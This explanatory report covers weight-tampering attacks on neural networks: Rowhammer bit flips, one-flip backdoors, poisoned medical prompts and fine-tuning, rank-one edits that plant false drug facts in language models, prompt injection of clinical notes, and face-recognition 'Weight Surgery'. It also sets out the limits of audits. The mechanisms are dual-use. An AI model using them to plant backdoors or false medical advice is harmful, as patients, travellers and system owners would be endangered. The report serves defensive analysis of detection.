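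Reporting the worst of 50 attempts makes the attack look slightly stronger than it is. With one of the damaging bits, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99% of the accuracy on average. The conditions matter more. As with GPUBreach, the attack was run on a shared card with error correction switched off. None of the flips that Lin and colleagues found fell on the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so they did little damage to networks with 32-bit weights.

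### Why quantized networks looked safer

Storing weights as 8-bit numbers could be a simple defence, because a stray bit flip cannot make a weight extremely large and so should do little harm. Hong and colleagues found support for this in a digit-reading network, where storing the weights with fewer bits reduced the share of vulnerable weights from 50% to between 1 and 2%.

Attackers could still damage a quantized network, but they had to choose carefully which bits to flip. The Bit-Flip Attack of 2019 used the weights and a batch of test data to find the most damaging flips, and DeepHammer carried out the same idea with Rowhammer in 2020. Such an attack needs 28 flips on average to ruin one small image network. Researchers concluded that random flips hardly affect a quantized network and that a serious attacker has to know its weights.

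*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) showed that the second conclusion is wrong. Its attack, CoarseHammer, exploits the few sensitive values that developers keep at higher precision when they quantize a network. In image networks these are usually the biases, often stored as 32-bit integers. In language models they include the normalization weights, which keep the numbers passing between layers at a steady size.

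Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes its value by 128 steps, while flipping bit k of a 32-bit bias changes its value by 2^k steps, which can be more than a billion. The steps are smaller for a bias, but not nearly small enough to make up for this. The network caps the result at the largest value its 8-bit format allows, but the affected part of the layer then produces that maximum for every input, so it carries no information. In five image networks and one speech network, the squared change in the final scores was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a flip in a typical group of biases as for a flip in a typical group of 8-bit weights.

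The first conclusion about random flips still holds. Between 90.3 and 99.8% of the stored bits in these six networks belong to 8-bit values, so a random flip is nearly always harmless. When Abumandour and colleagues made up to 64 random flips per run, the typical accuracy of five of the six networks hardly changed. The sixth stores almost a tenth of its bits in high-precision values, and in a third of its runs accuracy fell to chance, meaning the score of a program that always gives the most common answer.

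Flipping bits only in the high-precision values reduced all ten tested models to chance performance in most runs. The six image and speech networks fell to chance in at least 89.8% of runs, with no more than 32 flips. The four language models, which had between 1.5 and 3.8 billion weights, did so in at least 81.5% of runs, with no more than 64 flips. The typical successful run needed between 2 and 24 flips, depending on the model. Storing the other weights with only four bits didn't protect the models, because the high-precision values were left unchanged.

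Those runs were simulations in which every chosen bit flipped. Abumandour and colleagues also attacked nine of the models on a real desktop computer whose memory had built-in protection against Rowhammer. In the typical run, the language models' accuracy on a test with four options per question fell from 56–63% to 25%. The best image network's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 21.6%. A small network that detects whether a photograph contains a person fell from 85.4% to 52.8%, on a task where always giving the same answer would score 50%.

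The attacker never read a weight, so keeping the weights secret offers limited protection. Further training didn't reliably repair the damage. When the owner kept retraining the networks while the flips continued, the two most resilient ones still fell from about 95% to 16 and 25% on average. But the attacker needs to know the network's architecture, meaning its layers and their sizes, and must run a program on the same machine. Rowhammer can't affect a device that keeps the sensitive values on the processor chip itself. In a small share of attempts on the image and speech networks, the flips hit something else and crashed the program, which would have alerted somebody.

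### Planting a backdoor with one flip

A weight of 49,152 is useless for a backdoor because everyone would notice it. The attacker needs a change large enough to affect the answer when the trigger is present, but not otherwise. Early attempts used many bit flips. *TBT* (2019), which planted a backdoor by altering weights in memory, needed 84 for one small image network, according to *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) adapted the idea to the limits of real memory by making no more than one flip in each block, and its trigger worked on up to 95% of images.

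Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of bit flips to one with OneFlip, the attack they describe in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*. In their explanatory example, the flip doubles a weight from 0.75 to 1.5. On an ordinary image, the neuron behind this weight outputs 0.1, so its contribution to the score of the attacker's category rises from 0.075 to 0.15, which rarely changes the answer. The trigger, a faint pattern, makes the same neuron output 10, which raises the contribution to 15.

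The flip is necessary because the neuron also feeds into the scores of the other categories. Suppose the strongest competing weight is 0.9. In the original network, the trigger would add 9 to the competitor's score and only 7.5 to the attacker's, so the attacker would probably fail. After the flip, the trigger still adds 9 to the competitor's score but adds 15 to the attacker's.

Li and colleagues tested OneFlip on four image networks with 32-bit weights:

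| Images | Original accuracy | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Trigger works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, 10 categories | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% |
| Traffic signs, 43 categories | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% |
| Everyday objects, 100 categories | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% |
| Photographs, 1,000 categories | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% |

In one case that Li and colleagues published for others to check, a weight changed from about 0.107 to 1.707. Accuracy fell from 86.43% to 86.40%, or three fewer correct answers on 10,000 test images, and the trigger worked every time.

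Quantization protects less against backdoors than against general damage. A backdoor needs a weight to become only somewhat larger than its neighbours, and an 8-bit number can represent that increase. Li, Luo and Zeng (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, planted backdoors in quantized networks by flipping a single bit. On average, the trigger worked on 98.9% of images and accuracy did not measurably fall.

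These results assume that only the chosen bit changes, but in real memory other bits can flip with it. Roy and colleagues repeated OneFlip on memory modules from three manufacturers and included the effects of these extra flips. One network's ordinary accuracy fell from 93.3% to 75.2, 52.5 and 66.7%, and the trigger worked on only 70 to 86% of images. On a smaller network, the attack worked well on the module with the fewest weak bits but poorly on the other two. An attacker trying to plant a backdoor would often have caused general damage instead.

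Roy and colleagues' own attack, ROBBIN, accounts for the unwanted flips in advance. Its trigger worked on about 90% of images with all three modules, while accuracy stayed above 83%. That is more dependable than OneFlip, but the networks had started at 90 to 94% accuracy, and a careful owner could notice a drop of several points. Some of the attack's success was also due to the trigger itself, which covered about a tenth of the image and already produced the attacker's answer in 49 to 62% of cases when the smaller network's weights were intact.

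### Why general damage is easier to cause and to notice

Far more changes ruin a network than plant a working backdoor. GPUHammer needed only a handful of blind attempts to ruin one, and CoarseHammer can use a flip in any bit of the sensitive values. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker who knows nothing about an unquantized network still has a fair chance of breaking it. OneFlip, by contrast, plants a backdoor by flipping one particular bit, and the attacker needs a copy of the weights to find that bit and some ordinary images to design the trigger.

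Abumandour and colleagues quantified the difference. They modelled memory in which only one bit in 100 million can flip and an attacker who has searched one gigabyte of it. The attacker had a 0.26% chance of being able to flip one particular bit, but at least a 94.8% chance of being able to flip one of the many bits that CoarseHammer could use. Most memory has more bits that can flip. An earlier survey of 40 modules found a median rate of 33 bits in a million, and at that rate, by the same formula, the attacker is almost certain to be able to flip even one particular bit. The gap therefore matters most on memory where few bits can flip, or when the attack needs several exact bits. On memory where many bits can flip, the attacker's problem is instead unwanted flips, which spoiled OneFlip in Roy and colleagues' tests.

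An attacker who can edit the weight file can change any bit without accidentally changing others. Planting a backdoor still takes more knowledge than causing general damage.

General damage is also easier to notice, because it affects ordinary cases, but this depends on somebody knowing the right answers and on how common each answer is. A ruined network often gives nearly everyone the same result. If one person in 100 has the disease a network is meant to detect, and the damage makes it answer "healthy" every time, its accuracy is 99%, and the only sign of trouble is that it never detects the disease. Counting how often each answer occurs would reveal the fault much sooner than measuring accuracy would.

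A milder form of the same problem appears in language models. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, simulated flipping single bits in 8-bit weights and gave the models four-option multiple-choice questions. One method of choosing bits produced 64 candidates in a version of Llama 2. At least 14 of these flips made the model choose one option, usually A, for more than half of the questions, but reduced its accuracy by less than a tenth. Many other flips had almost no effect.

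### What an accuracy test can miss

An accuracy test runs the network on ordinary inputs and counts the correct answers. The first condition of a backdoor is that the altered network behaves like the original on those inputs, so a network with a well-made backdoor passes, and a larger test of the same kind doesn't help. Accuracy can even rise, as it did from 88.0 to 89.7% when Garg and colleagues planted a backdoor in a network that separates subjective from objective sentences. The trigger worked every time. Garg and colleagues suspect that the extra training examples they used for the backdoor were partly responsible for the increase in accuracy.

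To include the trigger in a test, the tester would have to guess it. ROBBIN's trigger is a coloured square of 10 by 10 pixels. With 256 levels for each of three colours, there are more than 10⁷⁰⁰ such squares, not counting the different positions each could take. Some detection methods search for likely triggers instead of guessing, and they catch some backdoors.

A test can also miss bit flips that exist only in memory. As Roy and colleagues point out, an auditor who loads a fresh copy from the file will test clean weights, even though the altered ones were in use until a moment before.

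There is also a theoretical limit to what tests can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) constructs backdoors that are undetectable under black-box access, meaning that no efficient program can tell the altered network from an honestly trained one by sending it inputs and looking at the outputs. An accuracy test is a program of this kind, so it cannot detect them. The paper also presents backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can read all the weights, but according to Choudhary and colleagues these work only in single-layer networks with random weights.

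Choudhary and colleagues extended this second result to image networks used in practice. Their method adds a faint pattern to some of the weights and covers it with random noise. Finding the pattern is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection, the statistical problem of telling pure noise from noise that varies slightly more in one hidden direction. That direction involves only a few of the many coordinates. Most specialists believe that no efficient program can solve this problem when the extra variation is weak enough, but nobody has proved it.

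In the experiments on everyday objects, the trigger worked on more than 93% of images. Three detection tools scored 0.12 on average, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The altered networks lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy, and a buyer who knew the original accuracy might question a loss close to 8.5 points.

The proof covers only a buyer who receives a network from a stranger and has nothing to compare it with. Even if the pattern is hidden from a statistical test, the added noise changes many weights. Anyone who has a trustworthy copy of the original weights can therefore find the alteration by comparing the two files, without knowing what the backdoor does or whether there is one.

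## Medical diagnostics: missed disease, false alarms and wrong advice

Altered weights harm a patient only if the network's output affects that patient's care. Whether it does depends on which systems hospitals use and whether a doctor examines the case independently of the software.

### What hospitals use now

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on it in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them, or 76%, and heart medicine is second with 154.

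The FDA's list shows what manufacturers may sell, not what hospitals use. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), by mid-2024 the agency that runs Medicare had assigned payment for only about ten of the devices. The FDA's list is also incomplete because the agency compiles it by searching public documents for AI-related terms.

Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a new clinical trial. The requirements may become lighter still, since FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists a September notice about exempting radiology software that detects disease or sorts urgent cases from this procedure. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) found registered prospective trials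 for only 34 of 1,357 devices. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmissions. This lack of testing makes tampering harder to notice, because a hospital that doesn't know how many cancers its software should find can't tell when the software finds fewer.

Breast screening has better evidence than most fields. The German PRAIM study, by Eisemann and colleagues, covered more than 460,000 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 screening centres. Dr. Web's *Erkennt KI Brustkrebs besser als zwei Ärzte?* reports that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women for further tests. More than half of the additional finds were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that doesn't always become dangerous. PRAIM was not a randomised trial, so some of the improvement may come from differences between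 the two groups of women. Hospitals can still compare their own results with its detection rate, but most products on the FDA's list have no such figure.

### Where a doctor still looks

The software in PRAIM came from Vara, a company in Berlin. In September 2026 Vara received European certification for a version that can report a mammogram as normal without a radiologist seeing it. Constantin (2026) describes the certificate as the first of its kind in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*. At least one radiologist still reads every examination that the software does not classify as clearly normal. Vara says that more than half of Germany's screening programme uses its software in some form, for over 250,000 examinations a month. The autonomous version is available across Europe, but its use depends on each country's guidelines, so the number of women it affects so far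 cannot be inferred from the certificate.

Altered weights could make this software label a cancer as normal. If the software only advises, two radiologists may still see the cancer. If it replaces one of them, a use that Vara has been allowed to sell since October 2025, the other may still see it. If it reports alone, nobody looks at the images, and the cancer goes unnoticed until it causes symptoms or the next screening round finds it. In PRAIM, the software tagged 59.4% of examinations as normal. If a programme let it report a similar share alone, no doctor would look at the images of more than half of the women. The threshold for autonomous reporting may well be stricter, which would reduce that share.

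Vara monitors the autonomous version with a system called ATMON, which tracks changes in the X-ray machines, system health and daily performance figures. If any of these goes outside its set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. This should catch general damage quickly, but it is much less likely to catch a backdoor that affects a few women a month, because the daily figures would hardly change.

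A doctor who looks at the images is only a safeguard if they are willing to disagree with the software. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by showing 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists put about 80% of the mammograms in the right category when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. Radiologists may be more careful in practice, when real patients are waiting for a result, but the effect in this experiment was large even among the most experienced.

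It probably also matters when the doctor sees the software's result. In the German programme, radiologists see the "normal" tag before they judge an image but see any alert only afterwards, so a false "normal" tag would help an attacker hide a cancer.

### Missed disease

Medical imaging experiments show that a backdoor can make a network miss disease when an image contains a particular mark. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) tested a network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Tamang added a small white square to pneumonia X-rays making up 1% of the training images (about 47 of 4,708) and labelled them "normal". The trained network then classified 98.9% of new pneumonia X-rays with the square as normal, compared with 2.9% for a network trained on unaltered images. The backdoored network was 86.9% accurate on ordinary X-rays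 and the clean network 86.6%, so an accuracy test on those images would not have revealed the backdoor.

When Tamang altered 10% of the images instead, average accuracy fell to 75.6% and varied widely between runs, so an attacker has a reason to alter only a few. The X-rays were only 28 by 28 pixels, so a three-pixel square takes up far more of each image than it would of a real X-ray. The result shows how few training examples an attacker may need, but not that the same number would be enough for a commercial product.

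Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, used larger and more realistic networks. They studied four medical foundation models, which are general-purpose networks trained on huge collections of medical images with their descriptions. One half of such a model turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other half does the same to a sentence such as "A histopathology image of a tumour". The model picks the category whose sentence lies closest to the image:

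answer = the category i with the highest sim(f_I(x), f_T([p; yᵢ]))

Here x is the image, f_I and f_T are the two halves of the model, yᵢ is the name of category i, and sim is the cosine similarity that face recognition systems also use. The prompt p comes before the category's name. A hospital can write the prompt by hand, but training it usually gives better answers. A trained prompt consists of numbers instead of words, and the rest of the model stays unchanged.

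In BAPLe++ the backdoor is in the prompt, which the attacker trains together with a trigger. The trigger is a small patch in the corner of the image plus noise too faint to see. The attacker might offer to train prompts for hospitals or might publish them in a repository. Khan and colleagues needed only 32 images for each category and altered 5% of them.

The tests covered 12 combinations of model and image collection, including X-rays of pneumonia and COVID-19 and tissue samples from tumours. The models put between 82 and 100% of images containing the trigger in the category the attacker had chosen. In 11 of the 12 cases, accuracy on ordinary images fell by no more than three percentage points. In the remaining case it fell from 58.5 to 47.2%, a drop that a hospital would almost certainly notice. Even before tampering, the models' accuracy ranged from 35 to 92%, and a clinic would not rely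 on the weaker ones for a diagnosis.

A compromised prompt can also work on a model it was not made for. Prompts that Khan and colleagues trained on one chest X-ray model were almost fully effective on another, although prompts trained on the second model worked much less well on the first. They also tried to repair the models by training a new prompt on clean images and pushing it away from the suspect one. This reduced the trigger's success rate from 99.6% to 5.1% in the best case, but in the worst case the trigger still worked on about two thirds of images.

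Because this backdoor is in the trained prompt, a hospital could confirm that every weight matches the approved copy and still be running a compromised system. The approved version therefore has to include the prompt and any other trained additions, because they determine the answer as much as the weights do.

Both experiments need someone to put a trigger into the patient's image. An attacker who can do that could also edit the image directly to erase the signs of disease, without touching the model. The trigger's advantages are that the same pattern works on every image and adding it takes no medical skill. But the attacker has to get into both the system that holds the model and the one that holds the scans, and has to return to the second for every victim.

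A backdoor without a trigger avoids this because it would react to something already in the image, such as the typical noise of one make of scanner or the look of one type of tumour. Zehavi and colleagues did something similar with faces when they made a network fail on chosen people. Neither Tamang nor Khan and colleagues tried it on medical images, so the following example is hypothetical.

### A hidden subgroup in numbers

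Suppose 100,000 people attend a screening programme in which software alone decides who needs further tests. Of these, 600 have cancer. The software finds 80% of the cancers, or 480, and wrongly flags 3,000 healthy people. Somebody then alters the weights so that the software misses every cancer in one subgroup. That subgroup has 30 cancers, 24 of which the software found before the change.

| | Before | After |
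|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 480 | 456 |
| Cancers missed | 120 | 144 |
| Healthy people flagged | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80% | 76% |
| Accuracy over all 100,000 people | 96.880% | 96.856% |

Twenty-four more people go home with an undetected cancer, but accuracy falls by only 0.024 percentage points. The reason is that cancer is rare:

change in accuracy = share of people with cancer × change in sensitivity = 0.006 × 4 points = 0.024 points

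No hospital would investigate a change of that size. Sensitivity is a much better measure because it excludes the 99,400 healthy people, but a fall from 80% to 76% is still hard to detect in a small sample.

Suppose the hospital tests the software on 200 known cancers, drawn at random from recent patients. The intact software would find 160 of them on average, and the altered software 152. The intact software's count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 5.7. If the hospital raises the alarm when the software finds 150 or fewer, it will wrongly suspect an intact system in about 5% of audits. The same rule will catch the altered system in only about 40% of audits. Catching it 80% of the time would take about 650 cancers, more than there are among all 100,000 people.

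The audit may also lack the cancers that the altered software misses. If the subgroup consists of images from a new scanner, and the hospital collected its test cases before it bought that scanner, the altered software will perform exactly as well on the audit as the original did. Adding more cases from before the purchase would not reveal the tampering.

The hospital can do better by saving the approved software's answer to each of the 200 images and comparing each one with the answer the software gives later. Intact software should give the same answers, so even one unexplained difference deserves attention. In this example, about eight of the 200 answers would change if the sample includes the subgroup in proportion. Testing only the subgroup would show the change more clearly, since the software would go from finding 24 of 30 cancers to finding none, but the hospital would have to know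 which subgroup to test.

The 24 additional missed cases are eventually found, but the software would have missed 120 others even without tampering, so nothing about the 24 suggests that someone altered the weights.

Reports about AI devices with no known tampering show how hard it is to establish the cause of a problem. in.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη πήρε το νυστέρι* (2026) summarises a Reuters investigation into unconfirmed reports to the FDA about dozens of devices. A heart monitor allegedly overlooked abnormal heartbeats, and an ultrasound device allegedly mislabelled parts of a fetus. At least 100 such reports concerned a surgical navigation system, whose owner replied that they show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. If investigators can't tell whether the AI contributed to an injury, they are unlikely to discover that someone changed its weights.

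### False alarms

Altered weights can also raise scores, so that a screening programme recalls more healthy women. These women may spend weeks fearing that they have cancer, and some may have a biopsy, which carries a small risk.

Human review works better against false alarms than against missed disease. Doctors look at every alarm, but under autonomous reporting nobody looks at the images the software has cleared. Further tests normally show that the woman is healthy, so the error is corrected, though she has to go through those tests first.

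Large numbers of false alarms are also easy to notice. In the example above, suppose the altered software flags one more healthy person in every 100. This adds 994 people, increasing the number flagged by a third, and lowers accuracy by almost a full percentage point, about 40 times as much as the 24 missed cancers did. Staff would notice the longer queue before anyone calculated the accuracy, and a monitoring system that counts flagged examinations should react within days.

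An extortionist might want a flood of false alarms to force a programme back to reading everything by hand. Vara presents autonomous reporting as an answer to a shortage of radiologists, so the programme may not have enough of them to do this, and appointments for people who really have cancer would be delayed. Staff who have seen too many false alarms may also start to dismiss correct ones. A few false alarms aimed at particular patients would be much harder to spot, because they would look like any of the 3,000 that the intact software produces.

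Language models can cause something similar by recommending tests that a patient doesn't need. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, fine-tuned several models on deliberately harmful answers and then gave them real patients' notes. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on normal answers. This is how often OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended each kind of scan:

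| Scan | After normal fine-tuning | After poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 49.5% | 97.0% |
| CT | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| X-ray | 71.5% | 98.0% |
| MRI | 45.5% | 97.0% |

A model that recommends an MRI for 97% of patients is easy to catch by counting its recommendations. The change for CT scans is harder to notice, because the normal model already recommended one for three in four patients. A CT scan also exposes the patient to radiation, so an unnecessary one does some harm even when it shows no disease.

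### Wrong treatment advice

A network that classifies scans can only choose between fixed categories, whereas a language model can recommend a drug and a dose. Mesko found no device based on generative AI, the kind that writes text, on the FDA's list in September 2026. In August, the FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate such devices (FDA, 2026). Doctors may still be using language models, because US law exempts some software that gives recommendations to health professionals if those professionals can independently review the reasons (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). The FDA's list therefore can't show how many doctors take advice from a language model.

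Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, provided the basic evidence that someone can plant false medical advice by editing weights. Their method relies on an earlier finding that language models store many facts in particular layers, in a form that resembles a lookup table. When the text mentions a subject such as insulin, a list of numbers k representing that subject enters the layer. The layer multiplies k by its table of weights W, and the result contains associated facts, for example that insulin lowers blood sugar. Han and colleagues changed one such table:

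W(new) = W + u vᵀ

W(new) k = W k + u (v · k)

The list v matches the chosen subject, and u moves the result towards the false statement. When the text is about insulin, v · k is large and the answer changes. For most other subjects, v · k is close to zero, so the model answers as before. The edit changes only this table, which holds about 1.1% of the model's weights.

Researchers tested the method on 1,025 false biomedical statements. Before an edit, the model assigned a much higher probability to the correct completion of a sentence than to the false one. Afterwards, the probability of the correct completion fell and that of the false one rose sharply. This also happened when the researchers rephrased the sentence, so the model had not just memorised a string of words. After one edit, the model GPT-J consistently described nitroprusside, a drug that lowers blood pressure, as a treatment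 for high blood sugar, even when asked about it in different ways.

The edits did not impair the model's general use of language. Han and colleagues found no change in its perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts ordinary text. The edits also produced the false answer more reliably than fine-tuning on false statements did, and they affected unrelated answers less.

In a separate test, they wrote 1,048 false statements, each linked to a question from the US medical licensing exam, and used them to alter a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights. The altered model gave a different answer from the original to 36.0% of the questions. Not all of these changed answers were necessarily wrong, since the original model made mistakes too. The other 64% stayed the same even though each question had a false statement written for it, but an attacker who wants to promote one drug needs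 only one of these edits to work.

Han and colleagues give examples of how such an edit could affect a patient. A model that gives the maximum daily dose of paracetamol as 8,000 milligrams instead of 4,000 could lead someone to take enough to damage the liver. Calling aspirin safe for all children ignores the risk of Reye's syndrome, a rare but sometimes fatal illness. They also imagine a drug company that makes a model recommend beta blockers as the only first choice for high blood pressure. A doctor or pharmacist would probably catch the paracetamol error because they know the correct dose, but a patient who asks the model directly would not have that check. The beta blocker advice is more dangerous in a clinic because it sounds reasonable. Han and colleagues argue that doctors under time pressure may not notice small departures from the guidelines, but they did not test this with doctors.

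"Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks" describes its edits, which change 1.1% of a model's weights, as hard to detect. This is true for tests of general ability such as perplexity, which are unlikely to reveal one false fact among thousands. A test that asks about the doses of common drugs would have a better chance, and comparing the weights with an approved copy would be more reliable still. In a model with six billion weights, 1.1% is 66 million, so the difference would be obvious, although finding out what the edit does would take much longer.

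Yang and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can corrupt medical advice too, even in a commercial model whose weights the customer never sees. GPT-4o recommended vaccination for 99.5% of patients after normal fine-tuning, but for only 20.4% after poisoned fine-tuning. The share of patients for whom it recommended a dangerous combination of drugs rose from 0.5% to 60.2%. After poisoned fine-tuning, Llama 3.3, whose weights are public, recommended dangerous combinations in 94.5% of cases. These models are now old, but the newer models in the study were no more resistant than their predecessors.

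On three standard sets of medical questions, the poisoned versions of GPT-4o scored at most 6.5 percentage points lower than the normally fine-tuned ones, usually less than four points lower, and in some cases slightly higher. A hospital that relied on such scores would probably have approved the poisoned models. But this attack is easier to notice than a backdoor, because the model gives bad advice to most patients and not just to those whose notes contain a trigger. Anyone who asked it about vaccines a few times would notice the bad advice. The attack also needed a lot of poisoned data. For some tasks, its effect kept growing until about three quarters of the training examples were harmful, and a contractor could hardly explain that many as an accident.

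Yang and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.3 and found that the weights added by fine-tuning were larger when the training data included more poisoned examples. Shrinking the largest of these weights reduced the success rate of one attack, which recommends needless X-rays, from 100% to 72%, but it helped less against others. Comparing weight sizes could help a hospital detect poisoning when it has no approved copy of the fine-tuned model, but it would still need a cleanly fine-tuned model to know what size is normal.

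An attacker may not need to change the weights. Yang and colleagues also left the models unchanged and put malicious instructions in the text that accompanied each patient's notes. GPT-4o then recommended vaccination for 6.5% of patients and a dangerous drug combination for 61.2%, results at least as harmful as those from the poisoned version. Someone who controls the software between the doctor and the model can therefore cause the same wrong advice with less effort, and every weight would still match the approved copy.

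## Access control: admitting the wrong person and refusing the right one

Tampering with a face recognition network can make it mistake one person for another or stop it from recognising someone. The harm depends on where such networks control entry and who checks their results.

### Where face recognition controls entry

Since 26 December 2025, the United States has required all non-citizens to pass a biometric identity check when they enter or leave, according to Nextgov's *Biometrics are now a ‘bedrock’ of traveler identification, CBP official says* (2026). Citizens can opt out and have someone inspect their passport instead. According to the regulation behind this requirement, the Department of Homeland Security's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2025), Customs and Border Protection (CBP) already uses facial comparison to check people who arrive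 by commercial flight, by ship or on foot. At departure, airlines and airports run the cameras at selected locations. CBP expects to cover all commercial airports and seaports within three to five years. Car lanes at land borders had no such checks in January 2026, because photographing everyone there would, in one official's words, "just shut down commerce".

Identity Week's *CBP doubles down on seamless global entry* quotes a CBP official who said the system had checked more than 803 million travellers so far, with match rates above 99%. The comparisons had exposed 22,000 people travelling under a false identity, or about one in 36,500. One Mile at a Time's *United States Secretly Expands Exit Controls For International Air Travelers* reports that the system confirms the identity of 52% of departing air passengers, although its writer was unsure which passengers this figure covers.

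Airport security checkpoints, offices and phones use face recognition too. A phone has to recognise only its owner, but an office gate may have to identify one employee among thousands.

The Department of Homeland Security estimates that the border system correctly accepts at least 98% of travellers and wrongly accepts 0.02%. The department requires the system to correctly accept at least 97% and wrongly accept at most 0.1%. It defines the 0.1% limit as a share of all travellers, nearly all of whom are honest, so it is unclear how often an impostor would get through.

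CBP buys its algorithm from an outside developer that ranks in the top five in most categories of the tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST tested the version the developer submitted, so the ranking is evidence about the border system only if that system uses the same weights.

One cloud service matches faces for all of CBP's face checks at airports, seaports and land crossings, so a single altered network could affect all of them. The department lists four main safeguards for travellers' data: encryption, templates that nobody can turn back into photographs, short retention periods and secure storage. These protect confidentiality but would not necessarily reveal a change to the weights.

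### Verification and search

In verification, or one-to-one comparison, a person claims an identity and the network checks the claim, for example by comparing a traveller's face with the passport photo. In a search, the person claims no identity, and the network compares the new picture with every photo in a gallery and returns any that are close enough.

US Customs and Border Protection verifies pedestrians against their travel documents where possible. For flights, it builds a gallery from the passenger list, using photos from passports, visas and earlier border crossings. The system then uses the traveller's face to retrieve their record, so the officer no longer has to scan the passport.

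Search is harder because every extra photo in the gallery is another chance of a false match. If each comparison between two different people goes wrong with probability f, and the errors are independent, a search through N other people produces at least one false match with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If f is one in a million, this is 0.03% for a flight with 300 passengers and about 4.9% for a list of 50,000 people. A separate gallery for each flight therefore makes the system more accurate as well as faster.

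According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), operators usually choose the threshold to keep false matches below a set rate, and accept the missed matches that result. Boarding gates and access control need a strict threshold because false matches must be rare and staff seldom intervene. Detectives looking for a suspect may use no threshold and review the most similar faces themselves.

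The same threshold can give very different error rates for different groups. With one algorithm, false matches were about 200 times as common for women born in East Asia as for women born in Eastern Europe, partly because the gallery contained more East Asian women. The Department of Homeland Security reports no measurable differences of this kind in CBP's system. Where such differences exist, an operator could mistake a false match caused by tampering for an ordinary error. NIST also cites the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system produced thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission. With so many errors, an additional false match caused by tampering would be unlikely to have made anyone suspect the weights.

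### The geometry of Weight Surgery

Zehavi and colleagues call their attack Weight Surgery. It has two forms: merging, which makes the network treat two people as one, and scattering, which makes it treat photos of one person as photos of different people.

The embeddings of one person's photos, drawn as arrows, form a narrow cone. The cones of different people are nearly at right angles to each other. The space has 512 dimensions, so it can fit a huge number of such cones.

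Weight Surgery flattens this space along one direction, much as a shadow on the ground loses the height of the object that casts it. Flattening and the last layer of a typical face recognition network are both linear operations, so the attacker can combine them by changing that layer's weights, without adding anything to the network.

A three-dimensional example shows how merging works. Suppose person A's arrow is (1, 0, 0), B's is (0, 1, 0) and C's is (0, 0, 1). Each pair is at right angles, so the distance between any two people is 1. Flattening the space along the line from A to B moves both A and B to (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the distance between them becomes 0. C does not move and is still at a distance of 1 from both.

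Real photos of one person vary, and flattening roughly doubles the distance between two photos of the same merged person, so some pairs would still be too far apart to match. Zehavi and colleagues correct for this by also stretching the space in the direction of the merged cone, which narrows the cone again.

To scatter a person's photos, the attacker flattens the space along the direction of that person's cone. Suppose two photos of someone give the arrows (0.1, 0, 0.995) and (−0.1, 0, 0.995), which point almost the same way, at a distance of only 0.02. Flattening removes the third number, which leaves (0.1, 0, 0) and (−0.1, 0, 0). These point in opposite directions, at the maximum distance of 2. With 512 dimensions, the arrows are mostly at right angles after flattening, which is still far enough apart for the network to treat the photos as two different people.

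The arrows for other people lose only one of their 512 dimensions, and that dimension mattered little for telling those people apart. The distance between two randomly chosen arrows grows by about 0.2% on average, according to the formula that Zehavi and colleagues derive.

The attacker needs the network's weights and some photos of the people concerned, but does not need the training data or have to know who is in the gallery or what the threshold is. The calculation takes almost no time because it involves no retraining.

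### How well it works

Zehavi and colleagues tested two versions of FaceNet, a widely used face recognition network, each trained on a different collection of photos. They measured ordinary accuracy on a standard test with 3,000 pairs of photos of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people. A harder version of the test replaces the pairs of different people with pairs of look-alikes. The table shows averages over 100 attacks on randomly chosen people.

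| Network and test | Accuracy before | After merging | Merged pairs that match | After scattering | Scattered pairs that fail to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network, standard | 99.35% | 99.30% | 94.82% | 99.32% | 97.41% |
| Second network, standard | 98.30% | 98.33% | 89.73% | 98.33% | 97.67% |
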